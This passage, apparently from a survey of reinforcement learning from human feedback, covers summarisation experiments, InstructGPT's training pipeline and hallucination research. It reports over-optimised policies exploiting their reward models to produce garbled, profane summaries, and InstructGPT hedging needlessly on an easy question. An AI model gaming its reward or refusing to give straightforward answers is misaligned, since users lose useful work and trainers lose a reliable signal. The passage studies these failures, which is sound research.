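In one post, a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics asked whether it was too late. A policy with a moderate penalty summarised this sensibly in two short sentences. An over-optimised one began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and ended with a profane demand to change some unnamed policy. nostalgebraist noticed that the over-optimised samples printed in the paper kept ending with the same rude phrase. The over-optimised summary still includes the poster's age, the hobby and plenty of other detail, perhaps because a preference for coverage remained when nothing kept the writing readable.

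Stiennon and colleagues compared the reward model with ROUGE, a formula for scoring summaries. They drew N summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. As N increased, and selection became stronger, the quality of the chosen summaries peaked with both scores, but with ROUGE it peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

No particular setting of the KL penalty guarantees that a model will avoid over-optimising the reward model. In the 2024 reproduction, two of the smallest models were trained with a penalty multiplier of 0.05. Their KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85, so the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward. The reward model's scores rose by more than this, and Huang and colleagues point out that the runs had therefore succeeded as optimisation. But the models'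 summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them to the Reddit posters' own summaries less than 20 per cent of the time.

### Cost and the 2024 reproduction

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and researchers also spent time on quality control. OpenAI argued that the method was still economical for a specific task, because a small model trained on feedback beat a supervised model many times its size.

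Few groups could check the results under those conditions, and the method is sensitive to small programming choices. Huang and colleagues rebuilt it using OpenAI's released comparisons and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models. They trained each size four times from different random starting points and published the failures along with the successes. They also listed more than 20 details that affect the outcome. For example, programmers commonly use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space, but a model trained that way may never learn to stop writing.

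Larger models did better at every stage. The reward model's accuracy on validation comparisons rose from 62.8 per cent at the smallest size to 66.9 and 68.9 per cent at the two larger sizes. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the Reddit posters' own summaries almost 80 per cent of the time. PPO models beat supervised ones at every summary length, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that length explains only part of the gain. The PPO models also won more often when they wrote longer summaries, so GPT-3.5, as judge, may favour length as the raters did.

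The results for the smallest model size are harder to explain. Its reward models agreed with human choices more often than chance, but with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The two larger sizes agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73 and 77 per cent of pairs. The smallest reward models may have been so weak that they were easy to exploit, which would fit the two failed runs.

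Huang and colleagues also checked how much training had changed the models' choice of words. Most tokens in the summaries were already the pretrained model's most probable choice at that point, and the changes were concentrated at the beginning and end of each summary. The researchers concluded that the ability to summarise comes mostly from pretraining.

Researchers still use the TL;DR task to test new methods. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), GPT-4 rated summaries from ordinary PPO above those from the supervised model 70.4 per cent of the time with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 68.4 per cent with Meta's Llama-2-7B.

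### The baseline that was too expensive

These later results partly answer one objection to the 2020 study. nostalgebraist pointed out that the same people had apparently supplied the training comparisons and judged the final summaries. Since the feedback model had learned what these raters like, while the supervised model had learned what Reddit users write, the raters were almost certain to prefer the feedback model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had not supplied the training comparisons, also judged the PPO models better. They are imperfect substitutes for independent readers, though, because OpenAI had trained both on its own human feedback.

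The other objection is that Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of trained raters' time on the feedback model and none on the supervised one, which learned from summaries written by Reddit users. They say in an appendix that a fair comparison would have required raters to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, and then ordinary supervised training on those summaries, which they considered too expensive.

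The gap between 43 and 61 per cent therefore combines the effect of learning from comparisons instead of copying demonstrations with the effect of using carefully supervised human work instead of free text from the internet. A supervised model trained on the raters' own best summaries would also have had the second advantage. The results show that a developer with a large stock of mediocre demonstrations can improve on them substantially by collecting comparisons, but not whether the same hours of human work would have achieved more if the raters had written summaries instead of judging them. OpenAI had no data on that question until 2021.

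## Demonstrations against comparisons for the same human time, 2021

In 2021 OpenAI tested whether an hour of a person's time is better spent on demonstrations or on comparisons, a test it had considered too expensive a year earlier. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained people write and judge summaries, and measured how long each task took.

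### Novels, one passage at a time

The project aimed to summarise whole novels. A program split each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage, then repeatedly summarised the summaries until one covered the whole book. To save human time, Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data only on the first dozen or so passages of each book.

Wu and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train three copies of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 human summaries respectively. People then compared pairs of summaries written by the first two clones, making about 5,000 comparisons for the first and about 10,000 for the second. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of comparisons and ran one round of reinforcement learning, starting from the corresponding clone.

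With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the model was about as good as one trained by cloning on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it was clearly better than one trained by cloning on 20,000. An additional comparison therefore helped about as much as an additional demonstration at the smaller scale, and more at the larger scale, as the returns to cloning diminished.

Comparisons were also quicker to make. People took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to choose between two summaries, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a comparison took 4. To avoid rereading, people usually compared three summaries of the same passage in all three possible pairs, which cut the time to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Wu and colleagues also briefly tried having each person write several summaries of the same passage, but stopped because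 the summaries were too similar.

The table converts the experiment into hours, at 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison.

| Training data | Hours writing | Hours comparing | Total hours | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | 0 | 1,083 | |
| 5,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 542 | 150 | 692 | About the same as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | 0 | 2,167 | |
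| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 1,083 | 300 | 1,383 | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

After the first 10,000 demonstrations, 300 hours of comparing improved the model more than 1,083 hours of writing. Even at 4 minutes per comparison, with no reading time shared, comparing would have taken 667 hours and still been a better use of time than writing. Counting bits per hour, as Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari games, would have led to the opposite prediction, that writing would help more. A written summary potentially contains thousands of bits, but most of them probably concern wording that makes no difference to quality.

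This is much better evidence than the 2020 results. The people who judged the final summaries had also written the demonstrations, so the cloned model had the same chance to learn their tastes as the model trained on comparisons. Length is also a less likely explanation, because Wu and colleagues told people to judge how good each summary was for its length, and found that length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

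Every model began with at least 5,000 demonstrations, so the experiment tested how to use the second half of the labelling time, not whether comparisons could replace demonstrations altogether. It also covered only one model size and one task. On whole books, reinforcement learning beat cloning by more with 175 billion parameters than with 6 billion, but the reinforcement-learning models in that comparison had also trained on much more human data.

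The threefold difference in speed also depends on the task. People took more than 12 hours to read a book and about one more to summarise it. Someone comparing two summaries would have to read the book too, so even an instant choice would save only about 8 per cent of the time needed to read the book and write a summary. Comparisons are quick when the input is short or when someone can make many of them after one reading.

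### What the rejected output adds

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic took sets of paired outputs, one better and one worse, and trained two kinds of model on each set. An imitation model learned only to give high probability to the better output. A preference model saw both and learned to score the better one higher, with the same loss that Christiano and colleagues had used for games. Both models used the same human work, but only the preference model learned from the worse output.

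The imitation and preference models were then tested on picking the better output in new pairs. The imitation model picked the output to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token. On OpenAI's summary comparisons, split into 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing, the preference model did far better. It also did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and on judging which of two situations is more pleasant. Across models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, its lead on these three tasks tended to grow with model size.

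There was hardly any difference on six other tasks, where an answer was simply right or wrong, such as whether a Python function passed its tests or whether an action was morally acceptable. Askell and colleagues call the successful group "ranked" and this group "binary". When quality comes in many grades, an imitation model must either train on only the best outputs, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. A preference model can learn from a choice between two mediocre summaries. On binary tasks, an imitation model has plenty of right answers to copy, and none is better than another.

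That explanation is plausible, but there were only three ranked tasks, and the division between the groups is partly a matter of judgement. Code can vary in quality even though, as Askell and colleagues point out, it either passes a test or fails. The imitation models also had an unusually strong start on the code task because they had already trained on a great deal of Python. Askell and colleagues suggest that this is why their result differed from recent work on maths problems, which had used thousands of times less training data.

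The experiment also tested models only as judges, not as writers. Askell and colleagues expected the reward for reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the quality of the judge, but they did not test this in the paper. Their code results give some reason for caution, because picking the preference model's favourite from a larger number of programs sometimes gave a worse program than picking from a smaller number.

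### Cloning, reinforcement learning and selection in WebGPT

OpenAI next compared the methods on a task where both kinds of data took a long time to collect. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web, following links, quoting passages and writing an answer with references. For each demonstration, a person did the whole task, which took about 15 minutes. A comparison took about 10 minutes, because the person had to read two answers and check whether their references supported them.

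Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and used 16,000 of the comparisons to train the reward model. They had to collect demonstrations first because no pretrained model had learned the browser's commands. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO and for best-of-N selection among the behaviour-cloned model's answers.

People preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the behavioural-cloning model's 58 per cent of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the cloned model to a single answer from it 68 per cent of the time. When best-of-N selection was applied to both models, the reinforcement-learning model was hardly better than the cloned one. On its own, however, the reinforcement-learning model needed to produce only one answer per question instead of 64.

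Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites and keep a good answer. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from cloned policies and best-of-N, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, so there are fewer distinct answers to select from.

The comparisons were still worth the time they took. People preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the clone's score on a separate reward model by about 0.13, which corresponds to people preferring the new answers about 53 per cent of the time. If that trend held, matching reinforcement learning's 58 per cent by cloning alone would take roughly 28,000 more demonstrations, or 7,000 hours of work,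 whereas the 16,000 comparisons took about 2,700 hours. This is a long extrapolation from 6,000 demonstrations, but the difference in hours is large.

A poorly tuned clone can make comparisons look more valuable than they are. Nakano and colleagues adjusted how many times the clone trained on its demonstrations and how much randomness it used when choosing tokens. These adjustments alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning. They chose the settings partly by the reward model's scores, so the baseline also benefited from the comparisons.

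### Written comments

A person who has read a summary closely enough to reject it usually knows what is wrong with it, and a comparison throws that knowledge away. For the flatmate post, someone might write of summary A, "This leaves out the money. Mention that she pays nothing and that the writer is thinking of moving out." Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, turned such comments into training data:

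1. InstructGPT writes a summary of a Reddit post, and a person writes a comment on it.
2. InstructGPT rewrites the summary 20 times in the light of the comment.
3. A program keeps the rewrite whose meaning is closest to the comment's.
4. GPT-3 trains on the chosen rewrites by ordinary cloning.

The person therefore supplies only the correction, and a model does the writing. With comments on just 100 posts, the resulting model's summaries beat the Reddit users' own 51.0 per cent of the time in a test on 100 posts. The standard error was 5.0 points, so a true rate from about 41 to 61 per cent would fit the result. A model cloned on InstructGPT's first attempts, with no comments, won 44.0 per cent of the time, with the same standard error, so the benefit of the comments to the final model could be chance.

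The evidence that the comments improved the rewrites is firmer. People preferred the chosen rewrites to the original summaries 67 per cent of the time. The rewrites included at least one point from the comment in 72 per cent of cases, against 15 per cent when InstructGPT rewrote without seeing it. But the method relied on more human input than the 100 comments, because InstructGPT had already been trained on a great deal of human data. The Reddit summaries were also an easy standard to beat.

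*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) fixed most of these weaknesses. For each of 5,000 training posts, the same paid worker made a comparison, wrote a comment and wrote an ideal summary. The workers' summaries beat the Reddit users' own 72 per cent of the time. Cloning on rewrites based on the comments worked at least as well as cloning on the workers' summaries at every dataset size. When a reward model trained on comparisons then picked the best of 64 outputs, the result beat the workers' summaries 50.8 per cent of the time. Using comments and comparisons together worked better than using either alone.

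The larger study also found that the 2022 method of choosing rewrites did no better than picking one at random, with a win rate of 48.3 per cent. Asking a language model whether each rewrite had followed the comment did slightly better, at 56.0 per cent. The approach needed a very capable model. In a simple test of deleting named words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 38.5 per cent exactly right, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version got 8.2 per cent.

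### Prices since 2025

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran more than 1,000 training runs on models with under 10 billion parameters. They used 100 to 20,000 examples, split in different proportions between demonstrations and comparisons. They trained on the comparisons mainly with DPO, which needs no reward model. They also gathered estimates of the cost of each kind of example, which the table shows beside the 2021 timings.

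| Task | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from novels | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes, or 1.8 in groups of three |
| Web research | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Human annotation, published estimates | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 |
| School maths, with GPT-4o doing the work | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |

A demonstration takes at most about twice as much human time as a comparison, unless people make several comparisons after one reading. The case for comparisons therefore depends more on what the model learns from each one than on the time saved.

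With fewer than 1,000 examples, Raghavendra and colleagues got the best results by using only demonstrations. Above that, the best share of comparisons grew with the number of examples. On summaries, helpfulness and school maths, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. They also simulated different prices, from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a comparison, as when a scarce expert has to write each demonstration, to a comparison costing five times as much as a demonstration, as when judging is harder. Demonstrations were worth buying beyond the initial stage only when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

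The summarisation result has the same flaw as OpenAI's 2020 study, since both relied on the same two sources of data. The maths data are more evenly matched, because GPT-4o produced both the demonstrations and the comparisons. On maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a comparison costs about $1.30 when a human judges it and between one and two cents when a machine does, including the cost of writing the outputs. They spent equal sums on each kind and used them to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Machine comparisons produced most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which the gains levelled off, while the same spending on human comparisons helped little. With $13,000 of human comparisons, two of the three models overtook the best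 versions trained on machine comparisons on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

The summarisation result probably depends as much on the texts as on the judges. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred outputs. In the human data, Reddit users and OpenAI's 2020 models wrote many of these outputs, while a much newer model wrote the machine data. Qwen-2.5-7B could already summarise fairly well, but it got worse when trained on the human data. Its win rate fell from 41 to 20 per cent with 230 examples and recovered only after about 6,000. Another language model judged all the final outputs. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but this comparison covered only 50 pairs per task.

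### When each is the better purchase

Demonstrations are worth buying first if the model can't yet attempt the task. Without them, WebGPT couldn't use its browser and small models couldn't set out maths in steps. When Raghavendra and colleagues trained a base model on 10,000 maths comparisons alone, it never properly learned the format. Spending a tenth of the same budget on demonstrations fixed this.

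Demonstrations also make better use of a person's time than comparisons when the goal is to teach a model that person's style. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, trained a model on a handful of one writer's texts, then had it write its own versions and counted each original as better than the model's attempt. This produces any number of comparisons without asking the writer to make any. In a preliminary test on a single person's data, a few demonstrations worked as well as more than 500 ordinary comparisons. In a larger test, 16 people each supplied four emails, mostly by editing drafts from GPT-4, and then judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. This method won 69 per cent of its match-ups, against 56 per cent for plain cloning. The participants already knew how they wanted to write, and showing that style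 took less work than describing it or choosing it from samples would have.

Comparisons become a better use of people's time than demonstrations once the model produces passable work that varies in quality, particularly if people can judge several outputs after one reading. This happened somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 demonstrations on passages from novels, and at around 1,000 on the smaller tasks of 2025. Comparisons are harder to justify for tasks with a clear right answer, because training the model to imitate correct answers worked about as well in Anthropic's tests. Written comments make sense when people's time is scarce and a strong model can do the rewriting.

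Machine judges are now the cheapest way to start, which leaves human comparisons for goals where machine judgements no longer help. Careless human data are not worth buying, however cheap they are. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three of their models less helpful. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, each carefully checked human comparison cost between 10 and 70 cents, and adding 12 million unchecked ones gave almost no improvement.

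## The three-stage pipeline for general instructions, 2022

OpenAI had tested its earlier work on human feedback mainly on summarisation, but only 4.2 per cent of the requests in InstructGPT's comparison data were for summaries. Open-ended writing, such as stories and advertisements, was the largest category at 45.6 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues kept the main parts of the 2020 summarisation method but changed where the data came from, how people compared outputs and what PPO optimised.

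### Prompts from customers, answers from contractors

The Reddit summarisers learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs. Candidates first took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they answered sensitive requests.

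GPT-3's customers rarely typed instructions, so the contractors also had to write the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early model on their answers, released it for testing in January 2021 and collected the prompts customers typed into it. OpenAI took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose prompts it had not used in training.

| Training data for | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What people added |
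|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Most of the roughly 13,000 demonstrations therefore answer prompts that contractors invented. The count also overstates their variety, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several training items by varying which examples the prompt included. Most of the answers were short. Half of those written for the contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

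OpenAI told the contractors producing its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned a slightly different standard from the one OpenAI used to judge the results.

### Ranking up to nine outputs

In 2020, raters had chosen between two summaries at a time. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts supplied roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI discarded the ties.

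The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine outputs contain less information than 36 separate comparisons would. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, the choice between A and C follows. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking without ties contains at most about 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for 36 independent choices. Ranking still saves a lot of time, because the contractor reads the prompt and each output once.

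The loss for one prompt x is the average of the pairwise loss over all its pairs:

loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In each pair, y_w is the output that the contractor ranked higher and y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the reward model gives four outputs scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the contractor ranks them in that order. The scores differ by 1 in three pairs, by 2 in two pairs and by 3 in one pair, so the average loss is 0.21. If the contractor had swapped the top two, one of the six pairs would change, and the loss would rise to 0.37.

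Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also reduced computation because the network had to process each output only once.

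OpenAI's researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, since training one with 175 billion was less stable. To check whether it had learned only the tastes of particular people, they divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 per cent of the fifth group's choices and 72.4 per cent of those made by the groups that supplied the training data. Contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

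### Pretraining text mixed into PPO

During reinforcement learning, the policy generated 256,000 outputs for its 31,000 prompts. The first versions of the model scored worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. OpenAI called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a training method that made models less capable.

The remedy was to keep some of the original training going at the same time. The policy maximised the sum of two averages:

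average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first average covers outputs y that the policy writes for customers' prompts x, and it is the usual reward with a KL penalty. The second covers passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. It is the cloning loss with its sign reversed, so it rewards the policy for giving those passages high probability. Paulus and colleagues had combined cloning and reinforcement learning in a similar way to keep summaries readable. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight times as many pretraining examples as outputs from the policy. In OpenAI's paper, the name InstructGPT refers only to models trained with this mixture.

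The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. SQuADv2 tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and DROP also tests counting and arithmetic.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
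| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixture recovered most of the performance lost during PPO. It helped less on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the model trained with the full mixture 15.2, so the score had already fallen with behavioural cloning.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the lost skills still did not fully return and the reward fell sharply. This was probably because the penalty measures change only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. It does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely require, such as translation.

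### How much each stage improved the answers

In the paper's best-known result, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. This figure combines the effects of cloning and reinforcement learning, so it does not measure what RLHF adds to SFT. The table gives the other comparisons, all between models with 175 billion parameters.

| Alternative | People preferred InstructGPT |
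|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| SFT on the contractors' demonstrations | 73.4 ± 2% |

In OpenAI's ratings, plain GPT-3 ranked lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, then SFT, with PPO highest. Adding pretraining text to PPO made little difference to people's preferences. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, so size mattered less than training. The 71 per cent in the table doesn't quite fit this order, because InstructGPT should beat prompted GPT-3 more often than it beats the better SFT model. However, the margins of error overlap, so prompted GPT-3 and SFT may have been close.

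FLAN and T0 are public collections of academic language tasks written as instructions. OpenAI used behavioural cloning to train a model on about a million examples from each, and these models beat the SFT model only 29.8 and 26.8 per cent of the time, respectively. The SFT model was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations, so the kind of data mattered more here than the amount. Academic collections tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

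The 73.4 per cent is the best estimate of what the comparisons added, but OpenAI also used comparisons indirectly to select the SFT model. The model's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but further passes improved people's ratings. OpenAI therefore trained it for 16 passes and picked the final version by its score from the reward model, which was trained on comparisons. Cloning without any comparisons might have done worse. PPO also started from a different supervised model, trained for only two passes through the demonstrations, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in.

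The experiment also did not give demonstrations and rankings equal human time, unlike the book-summary experiment of 2021, which nearly did. InstructGPT used 33,000 rankings of several outputs each in addition to 13,000 mostly short demonstrations. The SFT model might also have improved if the contractors had spent the ranking hours writing more demonstrations.

OpenAI hired a second group of people who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The objection that the same people supplied the training data and judged the results is therefore weaker here than it was in 2020. But both groups came through the same two hiring companies, so this doesn't show much about the preferences of people in general.

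Reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much computing as cloning. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO with pretraining text took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says the whole procedure used less than 2 per cent of the computing and data that pretraining did. It suggests that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

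### Anthropic's version without written answers

Anthropic built a similar assistant in 2022 without collecting thousands of demonstrations. Bai and colleagues described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They began with a method that Askell and colleagues had introduced the year before, called context distillation:

1. Researchers write a long prompt made up of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
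2. A pretrained model predicts text with this prompt in front of it.
3. The same model trains to give the same probabilities without the prompt.

The resulting model behaves roughly as if the prompt were always there. It then serves as the starting point for reinforcement learning, as the SFT model did for InstructGPT. Contractors talked to Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful reply, which Anthropic counted as the worse of the two. Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week on the new comparisons, which kept the reward model closer to the policy's current behaviour than a single round of comparisons would have.

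### Schulman's argument against cloning answers

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on InstructGPT, made a more specific argument for reinforcement learning in a talk in April 2023. It concerned hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements presented as fact. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his examples.

Suppose the demonstrations include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, cloning teaches it to answer questions using facts it has learned. Suppose they also include a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the model did not learn this fact in pretraining, cloning teaches it to guess, even though the demonstrated answer is correct.

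The person writing the answer can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. They may also write "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered, which teaches it to withhold facts. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* described this mismatch in 2021, arguing that a model becomes overconfident when its demonstrator knows more than it does and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less.

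Goldberg (2023), in a note expanding on the talk, limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its stored knowledge. The argument doesn't apply to summaries, where the facts are in the prompt, or to fiction. For knowledge questions, Goldberg proposes a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

Such a reward makes the best choice depend on how likely the model is to be right. Call the three rewards a, b and c, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering earns pa + (1 − p)c on average, which is more than b when

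p > (b − c) / (a − c)

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If a wrong answer earns −3 instead, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Trainers don't need to find out in advance which facts the model has learned, because the model makes its own attempts and wrong guesses lower its average reward. In behavioural cloning, the demonstrator chooses the target answer before the model has attempted the question.

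Schulman and Goldberg still saw a role for cloning before reinforcement learning. A model that never writes "I don't know" can't receive a reward for it. Demonstrations can introduce the phrase, and reinforcement learning can then teach the model when to use it.

InstructGPT's reward, however, was learned from rankings and did not have three fixed levels. Contractors could rank a correct answer above "I don't know" and a wrong answer below it, but the threshold for answering depends on the sizes of the gaps between the scores, which rankings convey poorly. Schulman acknowledged this weakness. He also said that people approve of answers that sound convincing, and that contractors often lack the information to check a claim. If they rank a plausible invention above an honest "I don't know", reinforcement learning will encourage the model to make things up.

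### InstructGPT's own figures

OpenAI's published results for GPT-3, SFT and InstructGPT can be used to test this argument. The table combines models of different sizes. Its first row covers tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, and lower scores are better. TruthfulQA, where higher scores are better, has 817 questions, many about common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

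| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

In its text, the paper compares rates of invented information only for GPT-3 (41 per cent) and InstructGPT (21 per cent), and concludes that InstructGPT invents things about half as often. OpenAI's announcement also includes the SFT model, which was trained by behavioural cloning. Its rate was by far the lowest, at less than half of InstructGPT's, which makes the improvement over GPT-3 look less like an achievement of reinforcement learning.

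The first row shows that training on human preferences can leave a model more likely to invent information than training on demonstrations alone. This does not refute Schulman, because the row measures tasks where the facts are in the prompt. Cloning was safe on those tasks, as it should be by Goldberg's account.

Length may explain part of the difference. The SFT model learned from short answers, which have less room for invented details. If both models invented details at the same rate per sentence, InstructGPT's answers would need to be only about 2.3 times as long to produce the two rates in the table. The instructions could also have contributed, since contractors ranked helpfulness above truthfulness when producing the comparisons.

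TruthfulQA is closer to the kind of question Schulman had in mind, and InstructGPT scored twice as high on it as the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues also scored the largest models automatically. The SFT model's answers were truthful 51.5 per cent of the time, but both truthful and informative only 27.1 per cent of the time. For InstructGPT, the figures were 71.2 and 68.9 per cent. Cloning had apparently made the model cautious without making it much more useful. However, the researchers acknowledge that this automatic scoring overstated the gains from PPO. Questions about myths also mostly test whether a model repeats popular errors, and are a weaker test of how it handles facts it never learned.

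InstructGPT could also be too cautious, even on an easy question. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging because contractors had been told to reward humility about uncertain facts.

### Experiments on unknown facts since 2024

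Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the claim about cloning more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each factual question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

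The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of them, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it had become worse at answering other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned)

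Both shares are fractions of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 per cent, and a model that has learned all of it should score about 36.4 per cent. In the extreme case, after 50 passes of training on only unknown facts, the model correctly answered just 55.8 per cent of the questions it had previously got right every time, compared with 95.6 per cent with early stopping.

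This supports the practical part of Schulman's warning, that correct demonstrations can make a model less accurate. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the loss in accuracy, which suggests simple precautions within cloning. But the experiment measured wrong answers to questions the model could once answer, not whether it would guess when "I don't know" was an option, so it leaves open whether a habit of guessing caused the errors.

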